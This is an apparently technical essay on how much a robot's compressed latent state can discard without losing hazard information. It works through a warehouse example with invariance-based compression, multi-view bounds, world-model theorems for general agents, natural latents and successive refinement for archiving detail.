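An invariance can be safe for a particular class of hazards, but none is safe against every conceivable hazard. It is safe for a class if, whenever the encoder merges two observations, each hazard in the class occurs after both observations or after neither. A hazard that involves chance must be equally likely after either observation.

We can work out the smallest safe latent state for any such class of hazards. Each hazard divides the observations into harmful and harmless ones. Grouping the observations that fall on the same side of every division gives the common refinement of the divisions. Merging observations within a group is safe, but merging two groups would mix harmful and harmless observations for at least one hazard.

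| Hazards in the class | Groups | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle in the first aisle" and "shiny floor" | 4 | 1.81 |
| Any that depend only on the obstacle and the floor | 8 | 3 |
| Any that depend only on the obstacle, the floor and the sign | 16 | 4 |
| Any that depend on a single part, whichever part it is | 32 | 5 |

The last class rules out all compression. Five hazards are enough: an obstacle in aisle 1 or 2, an obstacle in aisle 1 or 3, a shiny floor, a closed sign and a lit lamp. Knowing which of the five are present is enough to identify the exact observation. Since n yes-or-no hazards can separate up to 2ⁿ observations, a short list can rule out compression even in a much larger world.

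Kim describes a representation that is safe for a very broad class of rewards. If a designer can list every possible state of the world and knows how they follow one another, the agent can store the probability of each state given the agent's history. This "belief state" is enough to find the best action for any reward that depends on the listed states. The encoder can merge two histories only if they lead to the same probabilities. In the warehouse, where the robot sees everything, storing the belief state takes all 5 bits. It also protects only against hazards that can be described using the listed states, so if the list leaves out smoke, the belief state gives no protection against fire.

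The requirement is less strict if we tolerate some errors. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies an agent that must choose what to store before it knows which decision it will face. Suppose a monitor may be wrong about each of the five hazards above up to 10% of the time. The hazards depend on five independent bits, so the total minimum is the sum of the minimums for each hazard, and it falls from 5 bits to 2.66.

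Other hazards have more in common. The aisle, sign and lamp have 16 combinations, and there could be one hazard for each. Under each hazard, the robot skids on shiny floors and not on matt ones, except in that hazard's own combination, where it skids only on matt floors. These hazards also separate all 32 observations, so a perfect monitor needs 5 bits. But a state that holds only the floor patch is wrong about each hazard just one time in 16, so 1 bit is more than enough for a 10% tolerance.

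This is encouraging, because real hazards often share causes. However, the 1-bit state is wrong every time the exceptional combination occurs, and this doesn't show up in an average. Soltanalian also proves that the class must be restricted in some way. If an observation reveals a continuous quantity exactly, any latent state with finite information will do almost as badly as possible on some decisions with enough options.

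Reward grounding, extra sensors and calibrated caution protect against hazards that someone has identified. To protect against unforeseen hazards, a designer has to assume something about what they have in common.

### Changes that no task depends on

Cropping or brightening a picture doesn't change the answers to many questions about it. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out the minimum number of bits an encoder needs if a chosen set of changes doesn't affect the answer to any task of interest.

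1. The designer declares which observations are equivalent, such as the same scene at different brightness levels.
2. A task is invariant if its answer has the same probabilities for any two equivalent observations.
3. A label M gives equivalent observations the same value and all others different values.
4. Predicting M is itself an invariant task, and compression hurts no other invariant task more.

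The minimum number of bits is therefore

H(M) − δ = H(X) − H(X|M) − δ

where δ is the largest acceptable increase in average surprise on any of the tasks, in bits. If no hazard depends on the warehouse lamp, H(X|M) is 1 bit, and a perfect encoder needs 4 of the 5 bits. The saving can be much larger. Recording 1,000 coin tosses takes 1,000 bits, but if every task depends only on the number of heads, about 6 bits are enough.

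The guarantee gives little assurance about rare hazards unless δ is zero. The one-in-a-million smoke has an entropy of only 0.00002 bits, so with a tolerance of δ = 0.001 bits an encoder could drop the smoke completely.

The team tested the idea on photographs by adding a small compressor to CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. This setup roughly treats two images as equivalent if they fit the same caption. The table compares the size of the codes with that of JPEG files, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on CLIP's output before and after compression.

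| Dataset | Saving against JPEG | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 1,104-fold | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Pets | 150-fold | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Cars | 131-fold | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Caltech | 126-fold | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Food | 109-fold | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| PCam (biological tissue) | 64-fold | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| STL | 35-fold | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR10 (tiny images) | 7-fold | 95.3% | 95.2% |

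The savings of over a thousand times apply only to ImageNet, which has large files. The codes took about 1,200 to 1,500 bits per image on every dataset. Compared with CLIP's uncompressed output, the average saving was 11-fold.

Tissue lost the most accuracy, perhaps because captions rarely describe cells. A comparison of two smaller encoders supports this explanation. One learned from captions, and the other, SimCLR, learned from altered copies of the same image. After compression, the caption encoder was far better at identifying cars (68.0% against 29.6%), but SimCLR was better on tissue (81.4% against 78.6%). So neither set of equivalences was best for every task, even among tasks people had thought of in advance.

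A stronger assumption saves more bits. An experiment on handwritten digits tried three sets of equivalences, all of which preserved the identity of the digit, and the codes took 185, 79 and 5.7 bits. The 5.7-bit code treated all images of the same digit as equivalent, so the encoder did not need to keep anything about the handwriting.

The researchers also checked whether the CLIP codes had lost anything the eight tasks needed, by looking for images with different labels but the same code. They concluded that the codes had not. This test is weak because an encoder that gave each image a random code of over 1,000 bits would almost certainly pass it too.

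Even if a latent state contains the information a monitor needs, the monitor may be unable to use it. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information about Y is H(Y) minus the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve. Suppose a robot is in danger exactly when the floor is shiny or the lamp is on, but not both. A latent state that stores these two facts as separate bits contains 1 bit about the danger. A linear classifier can use none of it, because neither bit is informative alone and no weighted sum of the two separates the dangerous cases from the safe ones. An invariance that is safe for one monitor may therefore be unsafe for a simpler one.

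Some symmetries are easy to defend. For example, whether a robot skids doesn't depend on which way the warehouse faces. Invariance to standard image alterations is riskier. Brightness rarely matters for recognising a pet, but in the wax experiment the researchers defined overheating by the brightness of the infrared image, so an encoder that ignored brightness would have discarded the information needed to detect overheating.

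### Details that appear more than once

A designer who can't list the harmless changes might assume instead that anything important shows up more than once. Federici and colleagues make this precise for two views of the same thing, such as two photographs from different angles. Let Z be a latent state computed from the first view V₁, let V₂ be the second view, and let Y be the hazard. Then

I(V₁;Y|Z) ≤ I(V₁;V₂|Z) + I(V₁;Y|V₂)

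I(A;B|C) is the information that A gives about B to someone who already knows C. The left side is the information about the hazard that the encoder dropped. The terms on the right side are the information that both views share but the encoder dropped, and the information about the hazard that only the first view contains.

The proof is short. Learning about the hazard and the second view together is at least as much as learning about the hazard alone, so

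I(V₁;Y|Z) ≤ I(V₁;V₂|Z) + I(V₁;Y|V₂,Z)

The last term cannot exceed I(V₁;Y|V₂), because Z comes from V₁ and so knowing Z leaves less for V₁ to add.

The bound holds for any two views, so we can use the present observation as V₁ and the next one as V₂. If the latent state is sufficient for predicting the next observation, the shared term is zero. The loss is then at most the information about the hazard that is in the present observation but not in the next one. This gives an upper bound on what causal states can lose about a hazard that leaves no later trace.

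The old 4-bit state omits the rewired lamp, which warns of a forklift. If the next observation shows the forklift moving, the shared term is 1 bit and the other term is zero. An encoder retrained to predict that observation would have to keep the lamp, so its loss would be zero. If a shelf hides the forklift, the shared term is zero and the other term is 1 bit. The 4-bit state is then sufficient for the next observation but still loses the whole warning.

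The assumption also fails when two sensors measure different things. In the wax experiment, the gap between the estimates for the two cameras implies that at least 58% of the uncertainty about overheating depended on information found only in the infrared images. An encoder that kept only what the two cameras had in common would have lost most of the information about overheating.

Checking only consecutive pairs of views isn't enough either. Federici and colleagues give an example with three views, each an independent random bit, in which the hazard occurs exactly when the first and third differ. The first and second views pass the test for redundancy, because neither adds any information about the hazard to the other, and so do the second and third. But the first and third together determine the hazard. A robot could face a similar problem if a machine is dangerous only when its present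 setting differs from its setting two steps ago. A designer who compared only neighbouring steps would find no reason to keep either setting.

A designer can also create a second view by altering the first, as in SimCLR. Federici and colleagues prove that this is safe if the alteration preserves all information about the hazard. They note that if the alterations are small shifts of the image, the best encoder discards fine details of position. Losing those details would be harmless for recognising a pallet, but not for driving past one with two centimetres to spare.

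### Competence at many goals

Perhaps an agent that can do enough different things can't have missed much about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

A goal of depth n is a sequence of n subgoals. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

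|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. For instance, the agent can aim for an open door sign to close at most k times in n tries, or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent usually commits to the likelier outcome, so the value of k at which its choice switches is close to nP, where P is the probability that the sign closes on each try.

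If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for the sign, which closes with probability 0.1, is at most 0.045. For smoke that appears with probability one in a million, the bound is 0.00015, about 150 times the probability itself. The agent's choices could then be consistent with smoke never appearing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't require agents to learn low-probability transitions.

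The theorem is more reassuring about what happens after smoke appears. Smoke always leads to fire, so P is 1 and the permitted error is zero. But this result assumes that the agent is competent at goals involving smoky states, and there are no grounds for assuming that if neither its training nor its tests included smoke. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes permanent damage, and many of the most important hazards cause permanent damage.

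A deeper problem with using the theorem to defend an encoder is that an agent can know how the world works without knowing what is in front of it. A robot could know exactly how likely it is to skid on a shiny floor and still be unable to tell whether a particular floor is shiny.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment, so the distinction doesn't arise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that don't, and the result holds even if every state looks the same. In the proof, the agent uses the relevant probability to choose its first action, then moves at random until its goal succeeds or fails. Because there is no deadline, moving at random at that stage works as well as any other strategy. The agent must know the environment's probabilities but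 needs no information about its present situation. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) is closer to what we need, because it concerns an agent's memory as well as its knowledge of the environment. It shows that an agent that merges two situations will perform measurably worse if the tasks used to evaluate it often depend on a clear difference between them, which is a good reason to test agents on varied tasks. But this result covers only the distinctions that the tasks test, so it can't show that an encoder kept a warning sign that no task depends on.

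Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that any suboptimal agent of a certain simple kind will fail badly at some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably found a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the task used a pen and paper at uncertified ones. Certification requires a reliable outside estimate of each transition's true probability, which nobody has for an unforeseen hazard.

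*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a compatible result, proving that an agent competent only at the actions available to it must contain a partial world model. A robot that has only driven at walking pace may therefore have no model of how a loose wheel behaves at twice that speed.

Good average performance doesn't close these gaps. In the experiments by Richens and colleagues, every agent failed completely at some goals, yet its choices still revealed most transition probabilities accurately. This is encouraging for studying what an agent knows, but an accident may depend on one of the probabilities that weren't revealed accurately.

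An agent also needs to know more to handle new environments than to handle new goals. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Suppose spills and shiny floors always occur together in the warehouse. The robot can achieve its goals without knowing that spills cause the shine. But if the owner starts polishing the floors, the robot needs to know that a shiny floor may no longer mean a spill. Many unforeseen hazards come from changes like this.

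### Summaries that matter at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a low-dimensional summary of a system contains everything about it that is relevant far away. For example, a gas's effect on distant objects depends on quantities such as its temperature, not on where each atom is. If hazards depended only on such summaries, an encoder could safely discard everything else.

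*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a precise version of the idea. A summary of two variables is an exact natural latent if the variables are independent given the summary and either variable alone is enough to determine the summary. The paper notes that such a summary doesn't always exist and that interesting cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately.

The warehouse has no exact natural latent for its present and next observations because of the door sign. We can read the aisle and the floor from either observation, so these fit the definition. But all four combinations of present and next sign occur, so any summary of the sign that we could always read from either observation would have to be constant. The two signs agree nine times out of ten, so they are not independent given a constant.

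A robot is also usually close to the things that can damage it. The shine on one patch of floor matters a great deal to a robot driving over it, even if it makes no difference to someone in the next building. A summary of the warehouse that is good enough for planning deliveries across the city could omit the patch and still satisfy the hypothesis.

Some small causes also have large effects later. If a difference doubles at every step, it grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, and predicting the outcome to a given accuracy requires 20 more binary digits of the starting value. A loose bolt also begins as a tiny detail, though its effect is more orderly.

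A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that a bolt whose loosening leads to a crash does matter at a distance, so it belongs in the summary. But this makes the hypothesis less useful to a designer, who would need to know which details will have growing effects in order to build the summary. The summary also might not be small.

The requirement that each variable alone reveals the summary is also a problem for early warnings. A burning fire produces signs throughout the building, but the first wisp of smoke may appear in one corner of one image. As with the two-view bound, the assumption works better for a hazard that is well under way than for its first sign.

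### Keeping the detail for later

A designer may not have to decide in advance what will matter. In the 2021 paper, Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their compression gains require permanently discarding information, which becomes a problem if the tasks change. For example, someone might later need to outline every object in an image that the encoder has reduced to the content of a caption. Dubois and colleagues suggest keeping one original copy and compressing the duplicates. A robot could likewise plan with a coarse latent state and store the remaining detail.

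Information theorists call this successive refinement. In 1991, William Equitz and Thomas Cover showed that the coarse description and its supplement take no more bits in total than the detailed description alone exactly when we can produce the best coarse description from the best detailed one without looking at the source again. We may add randomness in doing so. In the information bottleneck version, "best" means that both descriptions lie on the bottleneck's trade-off curve.

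The warehouse meets the condition. The best 3-bit state holds the aisle and the floor, the 4-bit state adds the sign, and the full observation adds the lamp. The robot can plan with the first 3 bits and store the other 2, and the total is still 5 bits.

The condition fails in a simple example. Suppose a pallet is equally likely to be in any of six positions in a row, and we want the smallest squared error. The best two-value code splits the row into halves, and the best three-value code splits it into pairs. The middle pair straddles the halfway point, so if the code only tells us that the pallet is in that pair, we can't tell which half it is in.

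- Store enough detail to recover both codes. This takes 1.92 bits instead of the 1.58 that the pairs need on their own.
- Use a coarse code that we can work out from the pairs. The best one has an average squared error of 0.92 instead of 0.67.

The penalty may be small when details form a hierarchy, such as which half of the warehouse something is in, then which quarter. Soltanalian studies a family of questions about such a hierarchy. If the loss from leaving a level unresolved falls quickly enough as the levels get finer, an agent can store the first few levels exactly and drop the rest, using at most a constant number of bits more than the best possible encoder. Each longer record contains all the shorter ones, so the planner can use the beginning of the record and the archive can hold the rest.

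How much the robot has to store depends on how fast the importance of fine detail declines. If each level of the hierarchy matters half as much as the one before, halving the acceptable loss takes about one more bit. If level n matters 1/n as much as the first, so that the tenth level matters a tenth as much, halving the acceptable loss roughly doubles the number of bits. Small causes that grow into accidents would slow the decline, so the robot would have to store more.

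For actual images, the cost is easy to estimate. The table assumes that a robot records ten images a second, day and night.

| What the robot stores | Bits per image | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|
| Planning state with eight tokens | 128 | 14 megabytes |
| Compressed CLIP code | about 1,350 | 146 megabytes |
| JPEG file of average ImageNet size | about 1.5 million | 161 gigabytes |

Keeping everything for a day is practical for one robot. For 200 robots, it would take about 32 terabytes a day, so the owner would eventually have to delete or compress older records, and would again have to decide what to discard. Soltanalian shows that, for any single decision, the total loss is exactly the loss from the observation to the archive plus the loss from the archive to the planning state. Consulting the archive can undo only the second loss.

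A good world model can make the archive smaller, because the robot needs to store only what the model failed to predict. Given the previous observation, the next warehouse observation takes 1.47 bits to record instead of 5, with 1 bit for the lamp and 0.47 for the sign. The archive therefore keeps the unpredictable details, which training on latent prediction tends to discard. *MemoWM* (2026) studies a trade-off in this approach for agents with long memories. Stronger predictors make each stored experience smaller but take up more space themselves, so the best model size grows with how long the agent must remember.

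However, stored detail helps only if something prompts the robot or its engineers to look at it. An alarm that reads only the planning state can't prompt them to check the rewired lamp, so even if the lamp were recorded at every step, the robot would still drive into the forklift's path.

Random checks don't depend on the planning state, but a robot that examines a random 1% of its observations in full has only a 1% chance of examining the one that contains the first wisp of smoke. A separate monitor could examine every observation instead. This would probably take much less computation than planning with full observations, because the monitor runs once per observation while the planner runs its predictor many times. But the monitor would still need to recognise smoke as a danger.

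The archive is most useful after an accident or near miss, when engineers know what went wrong and roughly when. An unrelated lamp would match the forklift's starts on 20 successive steps only about once in a million times. Even if the engineers searched 1,000 stored details, the chance of finding such a match by coincidence would be only about 0.1%. Once they had identified the lamp, they could retrain the encoder to keep it, which would protect the robots in the other 199 warehouses if their lamps work the same way.
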